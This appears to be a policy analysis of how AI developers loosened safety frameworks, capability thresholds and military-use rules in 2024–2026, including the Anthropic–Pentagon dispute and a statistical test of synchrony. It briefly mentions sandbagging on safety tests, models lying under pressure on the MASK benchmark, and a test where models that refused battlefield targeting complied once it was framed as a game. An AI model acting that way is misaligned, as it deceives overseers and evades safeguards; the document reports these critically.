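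Anthropic's reports are a closer substitute for what they replaced. Anthropic must publish one at least every six months, which roughly replaces the old six-month trigger. But the schedule doesn't account for a sudden jump in effective compute. If Anthropic published a report in January and had a model with four times the effective compute in February, the old policy would have called for a comprehensive assessment in February, while the new schedule alone would allow Anthropic to wait until July. Anthropic would probably test the model earlier, since it also publishes test results in the system cards that accompany its models, but the jump would no longer require it to. Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the compute trigger.

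A dispute about Google shows how a trigger without a number works in practice. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had conducted further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

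A gain of 53 points on abstract puzzles looks like a "material increase in performance", yet Google could still argue at first that it had no new evaluation to publish. The puzzles don't measure danger, and Google may have done every test that was needed. Under a rule based on effective compute, the argument would have been about a quantity that Google knows. Outsiders would still have had to take Google's word for it, because companies seldom publish that figure.

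### The case against fixed numbers

A numerical threshold in a framework is usually a test score, which only approximates the danger. OpenAI writes that a capability decision should rest on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. It treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It also mentions sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. If a dangerous model scored low for this reason, a company that relied on the score alone would release it.

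Tests also stop distinguishing dangerous models from merely good ones once every new model scores near the top. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge reached that point, so passing them was no longer informative. The meaning of a score can change even before then. Magic, a developer of coding models, set a trigger at 50% on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench. Zhu found that in July 2024 Magic kept the trigger but replaced the comparison scores behind it with results for newer models on a different set of problems.

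A company that sets a numerical threshold early is also guessing. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" in the beta version of its framework. If the threshold is too low, the company may have to impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model. It will then have good reason to revise the threshold, but critics will accuse it of abandoning it.

### Whether anyone can see a crossing

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state explicitly how much risk it will accept, because otherwise its choice of safeguards implies a limit that outsiders cannot easily examine. They add that an explicit limit lets people notice when the company weakens it. They also want measurable thresholds for danger paired with measurable thresholds for safeguards, with a margin in case a dangerous ability appears unexpectedly.

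They accept qualitative conditions as long as these are measurable, which removes part of the disagreement. For example, whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job is a qualitative condition, but a company could test it by assigning the model a month of such work and having someone outside the company judge the results. That judge would have no standard for applying the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

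Vague thresholds cause the most trouble when crossing one is burdensome for the developer. Under Anthropic's old policy, that burden gave the company a reason not to declare a crossing. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. But an outsider can check that only if the threshold is clear enough to compare with the evidence.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over which safeguards its framework required. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity, and critics argued that this required safeguards against misalignment, meaning against the model itself acting harmfully. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is a research category without a threshold, and OpenAI said it had no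 robust way to test for it. The critics have the better reading, because the framework's table lists the misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models without that condition and mentions long-range autonomy only in the description of the risk. Safeguards that depend on a research category may also never apply if nobody can test for that capability.

The objections to numerical thresholds are good reasons not to let a score decide alone, but much weaker reasons not to publish a threshold. A company could commit to answering any score above the threshold with either safeguards or a published explanation of why the test was wrong, and still investigate models that score below it. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, but its framework does not state them. OpenAI also lets its Safety Advisory Group conclude from scores below those thresholds that a model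 has not reached High capability, which is hard to reconcile with its own warning that test results are only a lower bound.

### One score under xAI's old and new criteria

A week after xAI published its August 2025 framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on MASK, above the framework's 50% limit. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that carries out tasks than for a chatbot.

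xAI's defence is a version of the argument that numbers mislead. MASK tests what a model says under pressure to lie, and a high score may reveal little about whether it will sabotage a program. That would be a reason to set a different limit for coding models before releasing one. The clause Zhu quotes has no exception for them, and the planned thresholds on other benchmarks could have filled the gap.

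Under the June 2026 criterion, xAI could look at the same 71.9%, judge that MASK matters little for a coding tool, and declare the risk acceptable. That judgment might be correct, but a critic who disagreed could no longer point to a limit that xAI had exceeded. The old limit did not prevent the release, but anyone could compare it with the result and see the conflict, and xAI needed an argument for why its own rule didn't apply.

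xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, for which Gallagher reports a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty. On that reading, the model met the old limit by one point while lying in nearly half of the cases, so the limit was clear but lenient. The new criterion includes a margin of security that the old one lacked, and with a large enough margin xAI would have to hold back a model at 49%. The wording Zhu quotes does not specify the size of the margin, so an outsider cannot tell whether either model would pass.

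## Military exceptions in usage policies and contracts

A developer's rules on military use are mostly in its usage policy, its published principles or its contracts with defence ministries, so it can allow military use without changing its safety framework. OpenAI, for example, removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, a month after publishing its beta framework, and did not publish a second version of the framework until April 2025.

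Contracts matter most, because they can override a developer's usage policy and principles for one customer. Most of what outsiders know about contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, comes from passages that companies chose to publish, from court cases and from heavily redacted documents.

### From a full ban to an open offer

A developer can open its models to armed forces in steps:

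1. Under a full ban, no customer may use the models for military purposes.
2. Under a ban on weapons, armed forces may use the models for work such as logistics, but nobody may use them to build weapons or injure people.
3. With a listed exception, the general ban remains but does not apply to certain customers or uses.
4. Under a contract for any lawful use, the customer may do whatever the law allows, apart from anything the contract rules out.
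5. With an open offer, the developer seeks military customers and leaves the choice of use to them.

This order is approximate, because an exception can be narrower than a ban on weapons if it covers one agency and one task, or much wider if it covers whole armies. A contract for any lawful use can also contain so many exclusions that it works like a listed exception.

| Developer | Earlier rule | First change | Latest known position |
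|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on military and warfare use | Ban removed, January 2024 | All lawful purposes, with stated limits |
| Anthropic | General usage policy | Exceptions for government customers, 2024 | Any lawful use except two, which the Pentagon rejected |
| Meta | Ban on military use of Llama | Exception for US and allied security bodies, November 2024 | Exception extended to more allies |
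| Google | Pledge against weapons and some surveillance | Pledge removed, February 2025 | Classified-use agreement, terms unpublished |
| xAI | No known ban | None | Open offer |

### The changes of 2024 and 2025

The Washington Times (2024) reported that in January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" use from its terms. The change let OpenAI's work with the Pentagon proceed after confusion about whether the company's projects violated its own guidelines. OpenAI said it made the change to provide clarity and guard against danger.

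Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for government customers in 2024, well before its public dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, according to the court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Meta also kept its general ban on military use but added exceptions. Its policy for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, bars use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta exempted US government agencies, defence contractors and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to evidence compiled by the Future of Life Institute. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and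 the institutions of the European Union.

Meta has less control over those uses than a company that runs its models on its own servers. It advertises that government customers can download Llama, train it further on classified data and run it without sending anything to an outside company. Meta then cannot directly see what they do with it. It says countries must use the models ethically and in line with international law, but relies on those countries to comply.

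Google removed the language on weapons from its principles in February 2025, according to a Bloomberg report dated February 4 and cited in the Future of Life Institute's evidence. The old principles ruled out certain surveillance and technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They did not rule out all work for armed forces, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. OpenAI, by contrast, had previously dropped a full ban on military use.

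On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept later obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats.

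The contracts describe refining the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. Her point has some merit, but an autonomous system need not be a weapon; it could be a pilotless drone that delivers supplies. The contracts show that Anthropic had accepted close military work by mid-2025, but not that it had accepted every use.

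### The demand for any lawful use

A usage policy lets a seller forbid things that the law allows. A contract for "any lawful use" removes those extra restrictions, which matters most where the law is silent or out of date. For example, if a company forbids its customers to use a model to identify people from purchased location data, and no statute prohibits the practice, a customer with an unrestricted lawful-use contract can still do it without breaking the company's rules.

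According to Anthropic's petition, the Pentagon began insisting on "all lawful uses" of Claude in September 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The next month, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon wanted the "all lawful uses" term there too, and that OpenAI had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment.

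xAI had less to give up. It launched a line of products for government on the day of the July 2025 awards, and the Pentagon selected it for GenAI.mil that December. The Future of Life Institute attributes the phrase "without ideological constraints" to xAI in its summary, but its evidence sheet attributes it to Hegseth. The case for calling xAI's position an open offer rests better on its own marketing, which emphasises bringing AI "directly to the warfighter" and not safeguards or limits. Since it had no known military ban, xAI did not loosen one.

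The Pentagon then wanted to move the companies' tools to classified networks, which required new terms. Axios reported an agreement with xAI on 23 February 2026, OpenAI signed one on 27 February, and Google also reached one. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release classified-use contracts for companies other than OpenAI.

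It is therefore well established that military access grew, but not that all eight companies accepted identical terms. A company might have negotiated undisclosed exclusions or accepted the Pentagon's wording without any.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks unless it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company says it had agreed to drop every other restriction. If so, it was ready to accept nearly all of what the Pentagon wanted, and far more than its general usage policy allowed. The dispute was over the exceptions to a lawful-use contract. Emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, became public through the litigation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, they show a fight over guardrails,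 not access.

Michael describes the disagreement differently. In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms bar "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", both much broader than the two limits. He may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms and not its last offer, but he did not explain the difference. The Center for AI Safety and lawyers writing about the case, among others, also describe a dispute over two restrictions, so Anthropic's account of where the talks ended is more likely to be right.

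The talks broke down in public on 27 February, three days after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in version 3.0 of its framework. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. He also announced that no business working with the military could deal with Anthropic, even outside defence contracts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this wider ban beyond the department's authority.

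Officials gave more than one reason for the designation. Michael said at the time that someone might subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during a high-stakes operation. But a senior Pentagon official had already complained that the problem with Amodei was "ideological", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). A military buyer can properly consider a model's reliability in combat, but not the politics of the seller's chief executive. The courts later had to decide how much each had influenced the designation.

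The Pentagon kept using Claude after the talks ended, and even after Hegseth's ban. It used the models to support operations in the war with Iran, reportedly including identifying targets. Anthropic could refuse to sign wider terms, but its models were already part of the military's systems under earlier terms.

Whether Anthropic loosened its rules on military use depends on the comparison. Its rules loosened between 2024 and February 2026 as it gave the military steadily more access, but in two areas it kept restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. The contract was worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic estimates that the resulting designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic therefore belongs in a count of companies that reversed course on military work, but not in a count of those that accepted any lawful use without exceptions.

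### Two rulings on the designation

On 4 March the Pentagon sent Anthropic two notices under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the government's measures. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly defending its limits. The supporting evidence included an internal Pentagon memorandum showing that officials had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that Anthropic could have corrected the error if given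 the chance.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other companies. A government lawyer said the Pentagon would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

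Much depends on one phrase in the statute, which covers suppliers that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, every developer that decides what its model will refuse is manipulating it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading fits a law against sabotage better, since a saboteur hides a restriction and Anthropic had published its own. The majority's reasoning might also apply to other Pentagon suppliers, such as OpenAI, which keeps control of the safeguards on its models, if they disagreed with the Pentagon about what their contracts authorise.

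The two rulings concern separate designations, so both remain in effect. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, either with the same panel or with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case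 Next?*).

The talks had not produced a settlement by then either. On 20 November Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### The limits OpenAI and Google keep

OpenAI signed its classified-use agreement on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines" that prohibit using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

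The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than the company's red lines. It allows use "for all lawful purposes" and forbids independent direction of autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy, so if it stopped requiring human control for a type of drone, and no law or regulation required it, the clause would no longer cover that drone. Anthropic's prohibition would still have applied, because it did not depend on law or department policy.

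OpenAI replies that a later change in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published passage only partly supports this. One sentence cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but that sentence requires testing before deployment and does not forbid any weapon. The sentence on human control has no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may tie it to the rules in force when it was signed.

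The rule on surveillance had a similar weakness, which OpenAI partly fixed within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition barring intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including by buying commercial data about them. This closes an important gap, because agencies can buy data they would otherwise need legal authority to collect.

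Critics objected to the word "intentionally", which a former Pentagon official described to The Intercept (2026) as a "get out of jail free card". For example, an analyst could ask the model to search a large foreign dataset that also contains records of thousands of Americans, and say that any surveillance of those Americans was incidental. Whether the contract forbids the search would depend on how the Pentagon interprets intent.

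OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe that this provision was in the contract. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral. But OpenAI's own page gives his doubt some support. There, OpenAI quotes the new language on surveillance word for word but says only that the department "affirmed" the exclusion of intelligence agencies.

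OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It runs the models on cloud servers, controls the safety software around them, and has staff with security clearances working with the government. It can therefore look for violations itself, which is hard for a company that hands over its model and relies on written rules. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction makes such use harder but perhaps not impossible, since a weapon with a data link could receive instructions from a model elsewhere.

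It is unclear how freely OpenAI can use this control. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contradictory answers came from the government. It seems fair to conclude that the Pentagon asked for a more compliant model, but there is no proof that OpenAI agreed. The later agreement, of 27 February, has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it.

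Tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, give another reason not to rely on technical safeguards alone. Vals asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to pick out targets in simulated battlefield scenarios. The models rarely refused, and no safety filter blocked a request, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Models that refused often complied once the testers presented the scenario as a game. The safeguards OpenAI runs for the Pentagon may be stronger, but the tests show that a written prohibition does not ensure a model will follow it.

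In July 2026, OpenAI repeated its three limits in a set of national security principles that it says apply to its existing contracts. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Far less evidence is available about Google. The Future of Life Institute, citing NBC News, reports that Google has publicly opposed weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The word "appropriate" could allow a weapon that a person supervises only loosely, and a public stance binds Google less than a contract term would. The Google documents that The Intercept obtained have no oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet released Google's classified-use agreement, which may contain one.

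### The index's criticism and the case for defence work

In the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "previously banned military applications" and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. All four did move toward allowing military work, but their changes were less alike than this description implies. Google dropped a pledge about weapons and surveillance, Meta kept its general ban but exempted selected governments, and only OpenAI deleted a general ban.

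The reviewers also applied the criticism unevenly. By the institute's account, they explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose "questionable military engagements" they criticised. Anthropic is also the only company the institute advises to set stronger safeguards for military use. Yet of the four companies, only Anthropic is known to have lost its Pentagon work for refusing a demand. The reviewers did credit its limits on domestic surveillance, and it still had the best grade for current harms, a B-.

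Much of the criticism concerns a US strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, which reportedly killed about 120 children. The index mentions a reported link to Anthropic. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about the company's role, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg later reported that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, and that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed to the outcome.

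Even so, Amodei's answer shows that the two limits cover little. If a model suggests a target and an officer approves it after a few seconds' thought, the weapon is not fully autonomous, so neither Anthropic's prohibition nor OpenAI's applies. A reviewer who objects to all AI-assisted targeting will find both companies' limits inadequate, even if the companies follow them perfectly.

The companies defend military work on two main grounds, the first of which is need. OpenAI argues that the US military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it too, and Meta describes giving the United States and its allies the best tools as a patriotic duty. This is a reasonable case for supplying armed forces with some AI, but it doesn't settle which uses to allow. Anthropic also wanted to supply the Pentagon, and its two prohibitions would have allowed most military uses.

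The other ground is legitimacy. The Pentagon maintains that a private seller should not decide how a military fights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" than a company to decide how the technology is used. OpenAI takes the milder view that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. Unlike a chief executive, an elected government answers to voters, and few people would want an AI company to choose which wars its country may fight.

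But the argument works better for some limits than for others. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons mainly because current models are not reliable enough. A developer knows more than most customers about how its models fail, so it has good reason to refuse a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is about citizens' rights, and legislators and courts have a better claim than a developer to decide those questions. Even on surveillance, a company that declines to sell does not overrule the government, which can still buy from others. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day its talks with Anthropic broke down.

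Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, finds it worrying that companies have any power over such decisions, including which guardrails constrain a state's military. Her objection applies to strict terms as much as to permissive ones. She prefers independent assessment of the risks to companies' own forecasts. Outsiders cannot carry out such an assessment while the contracts remain secret, and Amodei's answer about Minab suggests that the companies cannot always assess the risks either.

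## Whether the changes came at the same time

The window that counts as "the same time" should be chosen independently of the dates of the changes, because anyone can draw a window around events that have already happened. Companies that review their frameworks yearly under California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice will all revise them within any twelve-month period, whatever their reasons, so the window has to be well under a year. It also has to be longer than a few weeks, so that a company has time to notice an outside event, draft a new text and approve it. Six months is a reasonable compromise.

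The table shows the main dates on which developers loosened each kind of rule. Some of these revisions also tightened other rules. The framework dates come from Zhu's collection.

| Developer | Pause commitments | Competitor clauses | Capability thresholds | Military exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 October 2024; 24 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 2024 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025; 22 September 2025 | 4 February 2025; 22 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | February 2025 |
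| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 | January 2024; 27 February 2026 |
| Meta | March 2025; 7 April 2026 | None known | None known | 4 November 2024; September 2025 |
| xAI | None known | None known | 30 June 2026 | No known ban to loosen |
| Naver | None known | None known | 7 July 2026 | None known |

These dates show when a text changed, not when the company decided to change it. Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 about thirteen months before that version took effect. The gap between two companies' publication dates could therefore be a year longer or shorter than the gap between their decisions.

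### The four pause dates

The claim about pauses rests mainly on the dates when four developers changed their texts: OpenAI on 15 April 2025, Google DeepMind on 22 September 2025, Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and Meta on 7 April 2026. Anthropic and Meta acted only six weeks apart, but the four changes span 357 days, so they do not fit in a six-month window.

A span of nearly a year might still be surprisingly short if such changes were rare. To judge that, one can calculate how often unrelated decisions would fall this close together. Suppose that each of n companies loosens its pause commitment once, and that the dates are independent and spread evenly over some period. The probability that all n dates fall within a fraction r of the period is:

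n·rⁿ⁻¹ − (n−1)·rⁿ

The formula adds the probabilities of two cases. In the first, the earliest date falls before the last fraction r of the period, and the other n−1 dates follow within a fraction r of the period. Any of the n companies can be the earliest, so this case has probability n·(1−r)·rⁿ⁻¹. In the second, all n dates fall in the last fraction r of the period, which has probability rⁿ. The sum simplifies to the formula above.

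Over the 24 months of 2025 and 2026, r is 11.7 divided by 24, or about 0.49. The probability that unrelated decisions by four companies would fall at least this close together is then 4 × 0.49³ − 3 × 0.49⁴, or about 30%. Over the 19 months from January 2025 to July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published its finding, r is about 0.62 and the probability is about 50%. If all four dates had fallen within six months, the probability would have been about 5% over 24 months or 10% over 19, and the timing would have been harder to dismiss as chance.

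### Why four dates cannot settle the question

The calculation assumes that someone chose the four events before knowing when they happened, but people noticed the changes first and grouped them afterwards. Most of the companies had also loosened their pause commitments more than once, so people could choose which date to use for those companies.

One could reasonably date each company's change by its first loosening instead of its best-known one. Anthropic's first came in October 2024, when it replaced its general pause commitment with a narrower one. Google DeepMind's came in February 2025, when it made a hold optional. OpenAI's date stays the same. Meta's depends on whether one counts the unlabelled edit of March 2025, which narrowed the scope of its whole framework. The four dates span exactly six months, from 15 October 2024 to 15 April 2025, if that edit counts, and nearly eighteen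 months if it doesn't.

The result depends heavily on which dates are chosen. Over the period from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to July 2026, the formula gives about 2% for the six-month span, 12% for the best-known dates and 33% for the eighteen-month span. All three figures are somewhat too low, because Meta had no framework to loosen until February 2025, so its date could only fall after that. Someone could argue for or against synchrony by picking the dates with the shortest or the longest span.

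The choice of companies raises a similar problem. The calculation includes the four companies because reviewers accused them of retreating. Five of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection have no second labelled version, so they contribute no dates. Leaving them out makes the change look more widespread than it was.

The dates don't rule out a connection either. If one outside event early in 2025 had persuaded all four companies to loosen their pause commitments, and each had waited for its next planned revision, the changes would have been spread over a year or so, much as they were.

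### How much each revision loosened

Tracking whether each revision as a whole loosened or tightened a framework gives a longer series. For each of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, the table shows how many of the materially changed commitments became looser. It leaves out commitments that appear only in the newer version.

| Date | Revision | Loosened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | 47 of 57 | 82% |
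| February 2025 | xAI, second draft | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | 30 of 32 | 94% |
| August 2025 | xAI | 17 of 27 | 63% |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | 17 of 23 | 74% |
| December 2025 | xAI | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| April 2026 | Meta 2 | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
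| June 2026 | xAI | 24 of 34 | 71% |
| July 2026 | Naver 2.0 | 11 of 15 | 73% |

The counts for Google DeepMind 3.0 are uncertain by one change. Another of Zhu's tables implies 17 of 24, or 71%.

The share of changes that loosened commitments was high from the start. Anthropic's revision of October 2024, which came before any of the four main pause dates, loosened 82% of the commitments it changed. If the industry had turned towards loosening during 2025 and 2026, the share should have been low at first and then risen. The pooled share was 78% before 1 January 2026 (113 of 144 changes) and 72% afterwards (117 of 162). If every change were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The changes are not independent, because one company makes dozens of them in a single revision, so the gap is even weaker evidence of a decline.

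Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for nearly half of the loosened commitments in 2026. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that loosened commitments falls from 76% before 2026 to 60% afterwards, so the other companies' revisions, if anything, leaned less towards loosening than before.

Three developers have more than one traced revision, so each can be compared with its own past. Anthropic's share rose from 82% to 93%, Google DeepMind's fell from 74% to 38%, and xAI's fell to 25% in December 2025 before rising to 71% six months later. A strong pressure acting on all three at once should have moved their shares in roughly the same direction.

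Developers revised their frameworks more often in 2026. Of the nineteen revisions in Zhu's collection, one came in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten between February and July 2026. As a result, the traced revisions loosened about as many commitments in those six months as in the fifteen months from October 2024 to December 2025. Loosening sped up because revisions were more frequent, not because they leaned further toward loosening.

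These shares are an imperfect record of when the frameworks changed. OpenAI's 94% comes from comparing its 2023 beta with a text published sixteen months later, so it combines changes the company may have decided on at different times. Zhu did not trace Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision, so the shares leave out one of the main pause changes.

### Deadlines and the timing of revisions

The clearest case of developers acting at the same time is February 2025. Between the 3rd and the 17th, eight of the twelve published a framework or a draft of one: Amazon, Cohere, G42 (a company based in Abu Dhabi), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The summit in France that month was the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. For seven of the eight, this was a first framework, so the deadline brought new commitments. Google DeepMind already had a framework and used the occasion to loosen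 it.

The revisions came close together again a year later, when Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all published new versions of their frameworks between February and 17 April 2026. But only Microsoft and Anthropic loosened most of the commitments they changed. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind together loosened 26 of the 53 commitments they changed, or about half.

Microsoft linked its revision to the law. The changelog in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a "one year update" that followed the completion of the EU Code, California's act and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI. The update widened the framework by adding harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks Microsoft tracks, but loosened it by doubling the interval between Microsoft's reviews of the document. The two new risk areas have little effect so far because Microsoft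 is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept.

The longer interval shows that a law can sometimes affect the direction of a change as well as its timing. Microsoft had promised more frequent discussions than the regulations required, then moved to the regulations' annual schedule. A legal minimum can raise a weak promise, but it also gives a company with a stricter promise a respectable reason to weaken it. The minimum is also unlikely to be demanding, because the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these laws, as Williams and Freund point out.

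xAI's dates fit the legal calendar even more closely. It published one revision on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and another on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission was due to begin enforcement. In December it also gave up the title "Risk Management Framework" for one that begins "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", close to the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 requires. The two revisions went opposite ways. In December xAI tightened three of the four commitments it changed and added five new ones, and in June it loosened 24 of 34. xAI explained neither revision, so the connection with the laws is an inference from the dates and wording. If the inference is right, legal deadlines can explain when xAI revised its framework but not why it tightened one version and loosened the next.

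The laws also coincided with a large increase in new commitments. Of the 173 Zhu found across the twelve revisions, 121 appeared in 2026. If every addition counted as tightening, the share of loosening would fall from 58% before 2026 to 41% afterwards. That assumption overstates the tightening, but the timing of the additions fits the view that companies were writing more for regulators.

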